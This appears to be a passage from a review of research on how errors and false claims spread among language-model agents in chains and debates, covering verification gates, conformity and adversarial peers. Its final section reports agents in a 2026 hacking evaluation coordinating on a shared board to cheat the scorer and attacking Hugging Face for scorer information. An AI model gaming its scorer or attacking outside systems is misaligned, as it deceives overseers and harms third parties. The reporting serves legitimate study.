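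The evidence for the other half of the paradox, that trust helps agents complete their tasks, is much weaker. Xu and colleagues say that task success rises with trust, but they give figures only for Llama, whose success rate rises from 5% and 22% to 71%. Those figures are the same as Llama's over-exposure rates, and the chart they cite for task success plots over-exposure. The study therefore does not show how much less useful work a less trusting agent would do.

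Some of the leaks may have been sensible. In one scenario, a gold company's warehouse is on fire, and an employee needs the password to help save the gold. A manager who refuses to share it may lose the company, yet sharing it is a failure under a strict count of revealed secrets.

The experiment measures what an agent reveals to a peer, not what it believes, so it cannot show whether a more trusting agent would also accept more false claims. The trust also came from an explicit instruction, whereas default trust usually arises without one.

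At high trust, both defences reduced over-exposure by about a fifth for DeepSeek and nearly half for Llama. Splitting secrets made the low-trust figures worse, which Xu and colleagues attribute to extra messages that their strict measure counted as slight exposure. The guardian agent made them worse only for Llama. Even with a defence, the trusting agents revealed too much in more than a third of exchanges. Both defences control what an agent sends, not what it accepts, so neither would help an analyst notice a wrong cost figure.

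## How an honest error travels down a chain of agents

When an agent makes an honest mistake, later agents may repeat it, build on it, drop it or correct it. In Singh and Pawar's financial-analysis chain, calculation and paraphrase made wrong numbers harder to find, and most of them reached the final report. In other experiments, most errors faded. This difference depends largely on whether a later agent can work out the right answer for itself.

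### Planting 346 errors

Singh and Pawar used 140 questions about company filings, each with a known numerical answer. After the researcher agent wrote its text for a question, a script altered two or three numbers in it before it reached the analyst. Across all the questions, the script altered 346 numbers. It raised or lowered dollar amounts and other large numbers by 15–40%, and percentages by 3–12 percentage points. The later agents received no notice of the changes and did their usual jobs, as they would after a genuine misreading.

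Two detectors then examined all four agents' texts. GPT-4o played a forensic auditor, looking for suspicious claims without access to the filing. A simple program compared each number with reference values, which included the known answer and the researcher's text from before the alteration. The table gives the share of planted errors that each detector found:

| Text examined | GPT-4o, without the filing | Comparison with reference values | Either |
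|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
| Analyst's | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer's | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer's | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of GPT-4o's decline came at the first handoff, when the analyst turned raw figures into calculations. Most of the rest came when the writer turned the calculations into prose, and the reviewer changed little. In the final text, both detectors missed 82 of the errors (23.7%). The paper says that every error was detectable at the first stage, but its combined figure for that stage is 97.7%.

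### How calculation and paraphrase hide a number

In the earlier example, the researcher's text gives costs of $71.2 billion, but the filing has $63.1 billion. At this stage, anyone with the filing can find the error by looking up one number. To check the analyst's 8.3% increase, which uses the wrong figure, a reader needs the costs for both years and has to redo the calculation. An 8.3% rise to $71.2 billion implies costs of about $65.7 billion the year before. If that earlier figure was right, costs fell by about 4% to $63.1 billion.

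The writer's phrase "significant cost headwinds" contains no number to look up, and the supply chain disruptions explain a rise that never happened. Singh and Pawar describe the error as passing through four states: raw fact, derived figure, narrative and, once the reviewer has approved it, "invisible".

Their detection rates do not show how much of the decline is due to errors being hidden, because some of the errors were no longer in the text. A later run had no checks and used Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4o mini for the agents. In that run, 96.8% of the altered numbers were present in the researcher's text, 92.2% in the analyst's, 65.9% in the writer's and 60.7% in the reviewer's. The writer had only 300–500 words and presumably left many figures out.

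A count of surviving numbers can also miss errors. If the $71.2 billion disappears but the 8.3% calculated from it remains, a search for the first number would miss the error. The study did not count the new false claims that agents built on each altered number, so it does not measure the growth that the word "snowball" suggests.

### Plausible and implausible errors

Singh and Pawar also tested whether a better model could catch the errors in the researcher's text, where they are easiest to find. Five models looked for them without the filing:

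| Model | All 346 errors | 270 dollar amounts | 49 percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 51.4% | 49.3% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.0% | not given | not given |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72.5% | 69.6% | 98.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 75.7% | 71.1% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 87.0% | 85.6% | 98.0% |

The models caught wrong percentages more often because these tended to look implausible. If a supermarket's profit margin jumps from 3% to 14%, a reader who knows the industry will notice. But a large manufacturer could just as easily have costs of $71.2 billion as $63.1 billion. The paper attributes the difference to shifts of 30% or more in the percentages, although its script added at most 12 percentage points. A more likely reason is that adding a few points to a small percentage changes it a lot.

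Singh and Pawar conclude that detection without the source has a limit that no model can exceed. This is sound in principle, because even a very capable model cannot tell which of two figures is right if both are equally plausible and equally consistent with the rest of the message. But their data do not show where the limit is. The five models ranged from 51.4% to 87.0%, and all are weaker than the best models of late 2026.

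Qwen caught 85.6% of the errors in dollar amounts, which suggests that most of them left some clue. The model may have detected a conflict with other figures in the text or recalled the company's accounts from training. It may also have flagged too many numbers. An auditor that flagged every number would score 100%, and the study gives no false-alarm rates for these models.

### Gates at each handoff

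A gate is a check that a message must pass before the next agent reads it. Singh and Pawar ran the Gemini chain in three versions: with no checks, with one check after the reviewer, and with a gate at each of the three handoffs. The gates compared numbers with reference values, allowing a 2% difference, and marked any wrong number with a correction for the next agent. They used no language model and together added about 0.9 seconds.

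| | No check | Check at the end | Gate at each handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors that survived | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Errors corrected | 26.6% | 26.3% | 54.0% |
| Reports with no surviving error | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality of report (1–5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

The gates clearly worked, but comparing them with the end check is unfair. Nothing acted on what the end check found, so it could hardly have lowered survival, and the difference of 2.3 points is probably due to chance. A fairer test would have let the end check send the report back for correction. That might have lowered survival considerably, since in the first experiment the comparison with reference values still found 67.1% of the errors in the reviewer's text. Singh and Pawar's claim that when to verify matters more than whether to verify goes beyond this evidence.

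The loss of quality is also uncertain. A model rated each report's internal consistency without seeing the filing, so its ratings could not reflect accuracy. In 87 of the 266 cases where the gates caught an error, a later agent removed the wrong number without supplying the right one, and the resulting gaps would explain some loss. But the end check altered nothing, so its reports should have scored about the same as those with no check, and they scored 0.28 higher. That difference is larger than the 0.23 by which the gated reports scored below those with no check.

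The gates also had a list of right answers, which a deployed system may lack. A deployed system may have the filing, but its gate would first have to find the right line for the right year, and would sometimes pick the wrong one. The paper reports only one false alarm among 266 interventions. But 266 is also the number of planted errors that the gates caught, so this doesn't show how often they would stop a correct figure that is missing from the list, such as a newly calculated ratio.

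### Testing the formula

Singh and Pawar model the chain as a first-order Markov process, in which the next step depends only on the current state. For a chain of n agents, they predict:

P(survival) = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ₋₁

Each s is the share of errors that the gate misses at one handoff. The three gates flagged 75.4%, 51.7% and 10.7% of the errors, so the predicted survival rate is 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893, or 10.6%. The measured rate was 16.2%. Singh and Pawar attribute the gap to gates that missed numbers in a changed format, such as "71.2B" for "$71.2 billion".

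A larger discrepancy concerns the gates themselves. If their misses were independent, 10.6% of the errors would have passed all three, but 23.1% did. The first gate missed 85 errors. By the formula, the other two should have caught about 48 of those, and they caught 5. All three gates ran the same program on the same reference values, so a number that the first could not match was likely to defeat the others too. (Fewer than 23.1% survived because some numbers dropped out of the text without any gate flagging them.)

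The formula also makes errors in narrative look harder to catch than they were. Singh and Pawar take the 89.3% escape rate at the last handoff as a sign that errors in prose are nearly unrecoverable. But that rate is a share of all 346 planted errors, including those no longer in the text. Dividing the errors flagged by the errors still present gives a different picture:

| Text the gate examined | Errors still present | Errors flagged | Flagged as a share of those present |
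|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher's | 96.8% | 75.4% | 78% |
| Analyst's | 70.2% | 51.7% | 74% |
| Writer's | 24.6% | 10.7% | 43% |

Errors in prose were harder to catch, but the last gate still found 43% of those it could have found.

The table also weakens the advice to rely mainly on the first gate. At least 60% of the errors that this gate flagged were still in the analyst's text. Some of those may be harmless, because an analyst could repeat a wrong number to say that it was wrong, and a program that matches numbers would count it as an error. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) documents a similar fault in a scoring model, which treated agents' reports of a teammate's error as their own errors. No version of the experiment used the first gate alone, so its separate effect is unknown.

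In the four-agent chain without checks, the share of altered numbers still present fell at every step, so the study also does not support the prediction that more errors would survive in a longer chain without checks.

### A chain in which errors faded

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) followed errors that models made on their own. They ran 250 two-agent chains and 250 three-agent chains on ten topics, such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. They split each answer into separate claims and scored the answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported content, partly by comparing it with reference facts and partly by asking a judge model. In the three-agent chains, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last.

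They followed individual claims from one agent to the next and found that the receiving agent corrected 35.2%, weakened 19.4% and deleted 11.4%. It preserved 21.3% as errors and amplified only 7.3%. Another 3.8% were overcorrections, which distorted or removed a true claim. Agents preserved a smaller share of errors at the second handoff (17.9%) than at the first (24.7%).

Factual accuracy fell slightly over the three agents, from 0.789 to 0.769, even though unsupported content also fell. Jamshidi and colleagues attribute the drop in accuracy partly to deletion and overcorrection. An agent can lower its error score by saying less, and the writer in the financial chain may have done something similar when it dropped figures, including wrong ones.

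The order of the models accounts for part of the decline. The published averages imply that in the main experiment GPT-5.3 always came first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The score could therefore be lower at the end because the last model was more cautious, and not because any model corrected the error. Jamshidi and colleagues also compared all six orders of the three models, and the final score ranged from 0.263 with Llama last to 0.338 with GPT-5.3 last. GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it came first and 0.33 when it came last. By this comparison, roughly 0.09 of the 0.15 decline remains when the model is the same, so the error seems to fade somewhat as it moves down the chain.

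Singh and Pawar tracked particular wrong numbers, while Jamshidi and colleagues scored whole answers, which can improve even if one bad claim survives. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the later agents saw the original question and all earlier answers, and they could draw on what they had learned in training about subjects like photosynthesis. The analyst in the financial chain had only the researcher's text, and a model is less likely to remember a particular company's costs.

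### Whether a later agent can work out the answer

Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of this information directly in *Re-derivability Decides What a Staged Agent Pipeline Recovers After an Upstream Fault*. They built a chain of four agents that in turn extracted the data from an arithmetic word problem, set up the calculation, carried it out and formatted the answer. Each agent after the first saw only its predecessor's text. They then put a false step and a wrong answer into the first agent's output on 120 problems, using four models.

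With this error in place, the chain kept 23–37% of its normal accuracy on three of the models. When Bu and colleagues also showed the original problem to all three later agents, that rose to 69–71%. The fourth model, Llama 3.1 8B, kept 67% without the problem and 96% with it, but its original chain solved only a fifth of the problems even without the error. Replacing the words of the problem with blanks removed the benefit, so the benefit came from the problem's content, not the longer prompt.

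The experiment also added an inspector, an agent that looked for errors. An inspector that saw the original problem raised accuracy by 36–61 percentage points compared with one that did not. On two of the models, the inspector without the problem changed no results. On the other two, it lowered accuracy by 13 and 19 points when no error had been planted. The reviewer in the financial chain was in the same position as the inspector without the problem.

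Passing on all the earlier agents' messages did not make up for leaving out the problem itself, because those messages contained the error. This result also limits how far the Snowball findings apply. Bu and colleagues point out that no widely used framework restricts each agent to its predecessor's text by default, and that some also pass on the original task.

Arithmetic problems are short, and an agent that sees one can solve it from scratch. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that their remedy partly turns the chain back into a single model call. Even when no error was planted, one direct call beat the original chain on three of the four models. If the source were a long filing, giving it to every agent would take far more computation.

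An agent that has the source may not use it. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, receivers sometimes gave up correct answers that their own evidence supported. Annotators read 60 of the receivers' explanations for these changes, and almost all cited relevant evidence but still adopted the draft's wrong answer. Telling the receiver exactly where the draft was wrong helped most. A general warning helped less, and pointing to the wrong place did not help, so a gate should identify which number is wrong.

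Rereading a source will not reveal an error in the source itself. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) planted factual errors in six kinds of multi-agent system that answered questions about Wikipedia articles. An error in one agent's input lowered final accuracy by about 2–4 percentage points on average, depending on the model. The same error in the agents' shared input lowered it by 16–27 points, presumably because no agent had a correct version to compare it with.

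Yu and colleagues also offer an alternative to the product formula. They measure how each agent responds to errors, then combine these responses along the route that messages take:

input error = A × errors in the source and in earlier agents' messages

output error = M × input error

A and M are tables of numbers fitted for each agent from pairs of runs, one with a planted error and one without. An agent can enlarge an error as well as reduce it, and several messages can feed into one agent. The predictions ranked the test conditions well, with a rank correlation of 0.83–0.85, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. They predicted the size of each effect much less accurately, and only slightly better than a single direct estimate from source to final answer. The model can therefore help a developer decide which system is more fragile, but not how many errors will get through.

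### Where in the chain to check

Singh and Pawar advise developers to put their first gate between the researcher and the analyst. This makes sense because looking up a raw figure is easier than reconstructing a calculation. Similarly, Bu and colleagues found that, on their main model, showing the problem to the first agent after the error raised the share of accuracy kept from 37% to 76%, using about 60 extra tokens per problem. Showing it to the next two agents brought no further gain.

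Both experiments, however, planted every error in the first agent's output. How much an early gate protects the chain depends on where errors start, because a gate at the first handoff cannot catch mistakes made later, such as an analyst dividing by the wrong number or a writer inventing a cause.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, studied where 220 failed runs of three existing agent systems went wrong. For each run, annotators marked the earliest step after which failure was inevitable. If a later agent had the job of catching a mistake and missed it, they marked that agent's step instead. Most of the marked steps came early in runs of Magentic-One, where an orchestrator directs a fixed team, and SWE-Agent, a single agent that edits code. In Captain-Agent, which assembles a new team for each task, they were spread throughout the run. An early check would therefore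 suit some systems better than others.

Early mistakes can also be the hardest to trace. In runs of Magentic-One, an automated method that could search the full record found the decisive step in 52% of cases when it came in the last third of the run, but in only 8% when it came in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that a bad plan may show no symptoms until later work fails. Records of what each agent received also help. Across the three systems, the method found the decisive step 30% of the time with full records and 17% with only the agents' outputs.

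Some errors need no outside check because the agent corrects them itself. *When to Intervene?* (2026) reports that agents recovered without help from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) in desktop computer tasks and from 66 of 201 (32.8%) in web tasks. The typical recovery took two steps. These agents could keep working on the same task and see the results of their actions. An agent in a chain can't do this once it has handed over its result and stopped, which is a reason to check at the handoff and not before.

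How the gate handles a suspect message matters as much as where it is placed. Gong and colleagues found that on database questions, discarding a wrong draft raised the receiver's accuracy by 10.9 points, while discarding a right one lowered it by more than 20. Discarding drafts therefore helps only if at least about 66% of the discarded drafts are wrong. On one set of reading questions, where wrong drafts did little harm, the threshold was about 94%. As the cost rule implies, a gate that corrects the message or sends the receiver back to the source can raise more false alarms and still be worthwhile.

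A developer can also wait to see how the receiver uses a message. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, estimate the risk that an agent's answer is wrong from its own uncertainty and from its exchange with each sender. For every exchange, their model learns one effect that applies if the sender was right (δ₀) and another if it was wrong (δ₁). It then weights them by r, the estimated chance that the sender was wrong:

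effect on the receiver's risk = (1 − r) × δ₀ + r × δ₁

A negative δ₁ means the receiver seems to have noticed the sender's error and corrected it. An earlier method assumed that a sender's error could only raise the receiver's risk. In tests on small models, the new estimates separated right from wrong final answers better than the baseline, by about 0.05 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The new method needs the receiver's reply, so it cannot stop an error at the handoff, but it can help choose which finished answers to run again.

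## How a false claim spreads in a group of agents

In a group discussion, an agent may object to a false claim that would go unchallenged in a chain. But an agent that holds a false claim can also persuade agents that were right. The outcome depends mostly on how many agents hold the claim and whether the others can check it.

### Debates with one, two or three misinformed agents

*Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, 2026) studies groups in which no agent intends to deceive but some have read something false. The researchers tested three open-weight models (Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B) on 1,142 questions. Some required common sense to fill a gap in a sentence, some asked whether most people would consider an action ethical, and others were factual questions that take several steps to answer. For each question, Llama wrote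 a false statement that pointed to a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and propaganda, for a total of 10,278 passages including the originals.

A single agent's accuracy fell by 12–43 percentage points when it read a false passage about its question, depending on the model and the kind of question. Irrelevant passages and filler text changed accuracy by at most 6 points, except that irrelevant falsehoods lowered GLM's accuracy by 19 points on the moral questions. The style of the false passage, including a persuasive tone, made little difference.

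In the debates, three copies of one model discussed a question for up to five rounds. None, one, two or all three had the false passage, and nobody told them it might be wrong. The group then chose its answer by anonymous vote or, under a rule the paper calls consensus, took the last speaker's answer.

Becker and colleagues compared each debate with a matched vote, in which the same model answered the question three times independently and the majority answer won. The passage was included in as many of these attempts as there were agents who had it in the debate. Two agents without the passage can outvote one misled by it without any discussion, so a debate that reaches the right answer in that situation does not show that discussion helped.

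| Agents that read the false passage | Accuracy of debate compared with the matched vote |
|---|---|
| None | No clear difference in 16 of 18 comparisons |
| One of three | Never significantly better; 7–12 points worse on moral questions under voting |
| Two or three of three | Up to 24 points better under voting and 29 under consensus, but not for every model |

When one of the three agents was misinformed, debate looked robust only because the other two outnumbered it. Discussion did harm on the moral questions because the misinformed agent sometimes persuaded a peer that would otherwise have voted against it.

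Debate helped when misinformed agents were the majority and would usually have won a simple vote. GLM and GPT-OSS did better with debate than with a vote on all three kinds of question. Llama did better on the moral questions, and on the factual questions when all three agents had read the passage, but about 7 points worse on the common-sense questions.

A group can recover even when every agent has read a passage containing the same falsehood, probably because the passage does not always convince the agent that reads it. In debates with one misinformed agent, that agent began with the intended wrong answer in only 30–64% of cases. An agent that disregards the passage can correct the others. Recovery was incomplete, though, and groups in which every agent had read the passage still ended 16–45 points below a single agent that had never seen it.

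Part of the gain may also come from a difference between the two set-ups. In the vote, the passage followed the question as extra information, while in the debate it was part of the description of the agent's role. A model may give the same text different weight in the two places. The falsehoods were also unusually effective, because the debates used only passages that two judge models had confirmed to be misleading. On the moral questions, these passages lowered a single agent's score by 57–81 points, compared with 27–43 for the full set.

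### More disagreement, not better persuasion

Becker and colleagues also studied how wrong answers spread between agents. Whenever an uninformed agent disagreed with a peer, they checked whether it had adopted the peer's answer by the next round. Uninformed agents adopted answers from misinformed peers no more often than from uninformed ones, and less often between the first two rounds. Part of that gap arises because an uninformed peer who disagrees is usually right.

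The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often. It disagreed with a given peer in 50–93% of cases, while uninformed agents disagreed with each other in 7–39%. As a hypothetical example, suppose a misinformed agent disagrees with its peer in 80 out of 100 debates and persuades the peer in a quarter of those 80. It changes 20 answers. An uninformed agent that disagrees in 20 debates and persuades its peer in 40% of them changes only 8, even though it is more persuasive when it disagrees.

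Peers adopted the misinformed agent's answer more often when it spoke last (24–62% of cases) than when it spoke first (0–17%). Under consensus, the last speaker also decided the group's answer. Voting was therefore safer on the moral questions with one misinformed agent, while with three, consensus was about as good as voting or up to 9 points better. A developer who doesn't know how many agents are likely to be misinformed can't tell which rule is safer, but can at least avoid letting the agent that reads the least reliable sources speak last.

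Correct agents were not very persuasive either. In five-agent debates on the common-sense questions, only 10–36% of the misinformed agents that started with a wrong answer finished with the right one. Uninformed majorities mostly won by outvoting the others, so a misinformed agent could still hold the false claim after the debate and use it in its next task.

### A one-sentence warning and a verifier

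Two simple safeguards gave very different results. The first was a one-sentence warning in every agent's instructions that any extra information might be wrong and should be checked against the task and the agent's own knowledge. When all three agents had read the false passage, the warning raised accuracy in eight of nine combinations of model and question type, by up to 18 points under voting and 28 under consensus. When just one agent had read it, the warning raised accuracy by 6–10 points, and only where the other two agents did not already settle the vote.

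People who are warned reject more truths as well as more lies, but Becker and colleagues found no clear sign that the warning led to more rejected truths in the debates. When the passage was true or absent, accuracy under voting changed by −6 to +3 points, and no change was statistically significant. The warning may have worked better than a general call for suspicion because it was about one specific source and included a way to check it.

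However, the study used fewer than 200 questions of each kind in the debates, so it could easily have missed a small loss from the warning, which would matter where most information is true. If the warning adds 18 points when the information is false and subtracts one point when it is true, it helps overall only if more than about 5% of the information is false.

The second safeguard was a verifier, an extra agent that read the finished discussion and listed every claim that the question did not support. The other agents saw this list before they gave their final answers and voted. In debates with one misinformed agent, the verifier changed 2–25% of the final answers but never raised accuracy. On the moral questions, it lowered accuracy by 7 points for Llama and 8 for GLM.

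Becker and colleagues blame the timing, since the agents had already stated their solutions. The verifier's task may be equally to blame. A common-sense question does not contain the facts needed to answer it, so true background knowledge belongs on the verifier's list as much as the false passage does. The verifier also had no source to check either against, much like the inspector in Bu and colleagues' chain that could not see the original problem.

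### Peer pressure on a single agent

Other researchers write the peers' answers themselves so they can control exactly what an agent receives. They take the idea from the psychologist Solomon Asch, who reported in 1951 that people often abandon a correct judgement when a unanimous group contradicts them. The tendency to adopt a group's answer is called conformity.

Hussain and Nielbo (2026) tested 23 open-weight models in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*. Each model answered a question alone, then again after reading answers attributed to its peers. The table gives the share of initially correct answers that the models changed to the peers' wrong answer.

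| Peers' answers | General exam questions | Difficult science questions | Short factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One peer, wrong | 11.2% | 36.5% | 42.5% |
| Wrong majority, one correct peer | 15.3% | 46.0% | 54.9% |
| Four peers, all wrong | 22.8% | 54.8% | 71.0% |
| All wrong, each expressing certainty | 18.6% | 48.2% | 58.3% |
| All wrong, each with a one-line reason | 24.9% | 54.9% | 74.2% |

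The peers were less persuasive when they expressed certainty and slightly more persuasive when they gave a brief reason. A dissenter who gave the right answer protected the model somewhat, but one who gave a different wrong answer did not reliably protect it.

Some of the models' correct answers were lucky guesses, which are easy to give up, so Hussain and Nielbo looked only at answers that a model had kept when a single peer contradicted it. Four wrong peers still overturned 14.7% of those answers on the exam questions and 34.4% on the science questions.

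Models with more knowledge conformed less, but larger models did not. On the exam questions, the conformity rate ranged from 1.8% to 83.7% across models and was highest in subjects where the models were least accurate. Models conformed most on short factual questions, presumably because a model cannot work out a date or name it does not recall.

### Whether wrong peers have more influence than right ones

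Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, argue that wrong peers do more harm than right peers do good. They tested four small models on 2,500 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered a question, read six simulated peers' answers without reasons, and answered again. In a mixed group, three peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one.

The models changed 15.6% of their right answers to wrong ones with the mixed group and 62.9% when six peers agreed on one wrong answer, an increase of 47.3 points. They corrected 32.7% of their wrong answers with the mixed group and 51.5% when six peers gave the right answer, an increase of only 18.8 points.

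The comparison is uneven because the mixed group already favours the right answer. Replacing that group with six right peers gives the right answer three more votes, while replacing it with six wrong peers removes all three of its votes and gives one wrong answer five more. Without the mixed group as a baseline, the gap is much smaller (62.9% against 51.5%) and varies by model. Qwen2.5 7B followed a unanimous group more than 95% of the time, whether the group was right or wrong.

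Hussain and Nielbo found the opposite. Unanimous right peers corrected 59.6% of wrong answers on the exam questions, 70.0% on the science questions and 94.3% on the factual ones. Unanimous wrong peers overturned smaller shares of right answers. Differences in difficulty complicate both studies, because the questions a model gets wrong are not the ones it gets right. Qu and colleagues suggest that the questions a model gets wrong are harder, and that an answer alone may not be enough to correct it. But a model that was only guessing may accept any answer its peers offer.

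In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) report that models in a simulated quiz lost more right answers to peer influence than they gained. Their formula for the net effect is:

change in accuracy = (share initially wrong × share of those corrected) − (share initially right × share of those lost)

A model can lose accuracy in this way even if it is easier to correct than to mislead. If 60% of its answers are right at first, and it then changes 30% of those to wrong answers and corrects 40% of the others, it loses 18 percentage points of accuracy and gains 16.

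The quiz also gave the models more chances to abandon right answers than to adopt them. The peers chose at random between agreeing with the model and opposing it in one of two ways. If the model was right, both kinds of opposition put forward a wrong answer, but if it was wrong, only one kind supplied the right answer. Qwen2.5 14B adopted the right answer about 67–73% of the time when peers supplied it, depending on how often they had agreed with the model before. It gave up a right answer only 26–49% of the time when peers opposed it.

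These experiments do not establish that agents are generally easier to mislead than to correct. Becker and colleagues found the opposite on their common-sense questions. One agent with a true passage improved the group's results by 48–81% as much as three such agents did, while one misinformed agent did 25–28% as much damage as three.

Qu and colleagues also identify a danger that does not depend on this comparison. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, models that had started with a different wrong answer switched to the peers' answer 56.8% of the time. Agents that would have made different mistakes end up making the same one, so a later vote among them is less likely to expose it.

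### Resisting wrong peers without ignoring right ones

An agent that never changes its answer resists wrong peers but also ignores correct ones. Hussain and Nielbo therefore measured how often each model kept a right answer when its peers were wrong (resistance) and how often it adopted a right answer when it had been wrong (receptivity). They tried five prompts that asked for an immediate answer. One, which asked the model to reflect, raised resistance by 7.9 points on the exam questions and lowered receptivity by 15.3. Another, which they wrote to improve both, raised resistance by 4.9 points and lowered receptivity by 10.7.

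Across the five prompts and the unaided models, receptivity to right peers fell almost linearly as resistance to wrong ones rose. The researchers' explanation is that a confident wrong peer and a confident right one look the same to a model, so a prompt that makes the model trust itself more makes it reject both.

Reasoning before answering was the one exception, and only in subjects such as mathematics and physics, where a model can work out the answer. There it raised resistance by 7.2 points and receptivity by 9.6. It made no clear difference to either in subjects that depend on recall. Hussain and Nielbo divided the subjects this way after seeing a similar pattern across their question sets, so the result needs to be confirmed on new questions.

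Qu and colleagues found less benefit from reasoning. When a model's peers all gave the same wrong answer, asking the model to think step by step cut the share of right answers it abandoned from 63.9% to 36.5%, but it also made the model less likely to accept corrections. Their models were smaller, and each had already reasoned to a first answer, which was still in its context when it read its peers' answers. A model that has written an argument for a wrong answer may keep following that argument. An agent's initial reasoning counts as evidence only if the agent is good enough at the task.

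The warning in Becker and colleagues' debates seems to avoid this trade-off, because it helped against false passages with no measurable loss on true ones. However, it was about a piece of background information, while the prompts in the other two studies were about the peers' answers. The agents in the debates could also discuss the question before answering. The warning may have worked by prompting them to do so, and it might help much less if an agent has to answer at once or cannot check the information.

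### Past agreement, stronger peers and longer arguments

An agent could in principle use its peers' records to decide whom to believe. Song and colleagues gave each model a history of earlier quiz rounds in which its peers had never, sometimes or always agreed with it. As that agreement rose from 0% to 100%, Qwen2.5 14B kept fewer of the right answers that its peers opposed. The share it kept fell from 67.5% to 54.0% when the peers proposed the most plausible wrong answer, and from 73.6% to 51.2% when they proposed the least plausible one.

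The same rapport made the model only slightly more willing to accept a right answer (from 67.1% to 72.5%). Song and colleagues call past agreement "trust", but a peer earned it by matching the model's earlier answers, whether or not those were correct. Two agents with the same misconceptions would therefore come to trust each other. A record of how often each peer had been right would be more useful, but somebody would have to check the answers to compile it.

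In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent read the opinions of five peers and give the final answer. Up to five of the peers had secret instructions to argue for a wrong answer, and the rest tried to answer correctly. Most models withstood one or two adversaries, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B fell below 10%. A reasoning model was similarly susceptible when it gave the final answer.

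A lone adversary in Ko and colleagues' group had four honest peers to contradict it, which may explain why this threshold seems to conflict with Hussain and Nielbo's result that a single wrong peer can overturn many right answers. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, the model heard from only that one peer. Each additional adversary in Ko and colleagues' group also replaced an honest peer, so the collapse may have come as much from having fewer honest peers as from having more adversaries.

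The quality of the arguments also mattered. More capable models made more damaging adversaries, even though the deciding agent was not told which model had written an argument. Longer arguments did more harm too. As a single adversary's argument grew from one sentence to three paragraphs, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 7B on questions about social stereotypes fell by about 3–4 points. Qwen2.5 14B lost about 10 points on the questions where the text supplied the answer, and almost none where it did not. Ko and colleagues compare this to the way people mistake talkativeness for competence. But a longer argument can also contain more invented evidence, so length itself may not be the cause.

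Ko and colleagues found that appeals to credibility or logic made three adversaries more effective against Qwen2.5 14B on exam questions, but had no extra effect on the 7B model. Becker and colleagues found that style had almost no effect and that misinformed agents were not especially persuasive. The results probably differ because Ko and colleagues' adversaries were trying to win, while Becker and colleagues' agents were repeating something they had read. The same false claim is therefore likely to spread less effectively as an honest error than as a lie told by a capable model.

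### A message board shared by about 1,200 agents

All of these groups were small, and their members discussed one question at a time. A much larger group formed outside these experiments in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there. Many had impossible tasks and used the board to look for ways to cheat the automatic scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly to find information about the scorer.

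METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main public source on their behaviour. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, carried out the investigation with a researcher from Redwood Research. Most of the roughly 1,300 transcripts were so long that the investigators relied on AI agents to analyse them, and they warn that the agents doing the analysis made mistakes. The report gives examples of how agents responded to posts, but the investigators did not count how many posts were believed, checked or rejected.

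The most consequential false belief on the board was that the scorer would check how agents had obtained an answer and reject any obtained in the wrong way. The agents inferred this from the published description of the test. According to METR, OpenAI had not implemented this check. Hundreds of agents still spent days trying to get around it.

The agents formed this belief by misjudging the same document in the same way, not by copying one agent's mistake. Most of them were instances of the same model. An agent that looked to its peers for confirmation would have found plenty, but all of it came from one source. Agents also stopped running once they submitted their work, so they could not report later that the check did not exist.

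Some agents accepted a peer's conclusions without checking them. One received an earlier agent's notes on the same task, including the mistaken claim about the scorer. It reasoned that it did not need to look at a certain piece of source code because its predecessor had already inspected it. It then directed work by hundreds of other agents. Agents accept a peer's report in much the same way in ordinary handoffs.

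Agents were better at correcting claims that events could disprove. Their computing environments sometimes restarted without warning, and one agent predicted the next wave of restarts from very little evidence. When the prediction failed, others quickly pointed it out. An early theory that memory errors caused the restarts also lost support as agents reported counterexamples. But another agent later made a similar forecast from the interval between two waves and persuaded some peers to bring their plans forward. No restarts came at the predicted time.

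A second agent had confirmed at least one important claim before most agents acted on it. One agent reported a way to extract files from a Hugging Face server, another reproduced the result and posted it, and hundreds then turned to the attack. METR does not show that these hundreds had been waiting for confirmation, and many had only a vague idea of how the attack would help them.

Few agents seem to have joined simply because a peer told them to. The investigators used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. According to this classification, only 25 joined partly because of an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, while 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it. Most were therefore pursuing an aim of their own, though that aim was shaped in large part by the false belief they shared.

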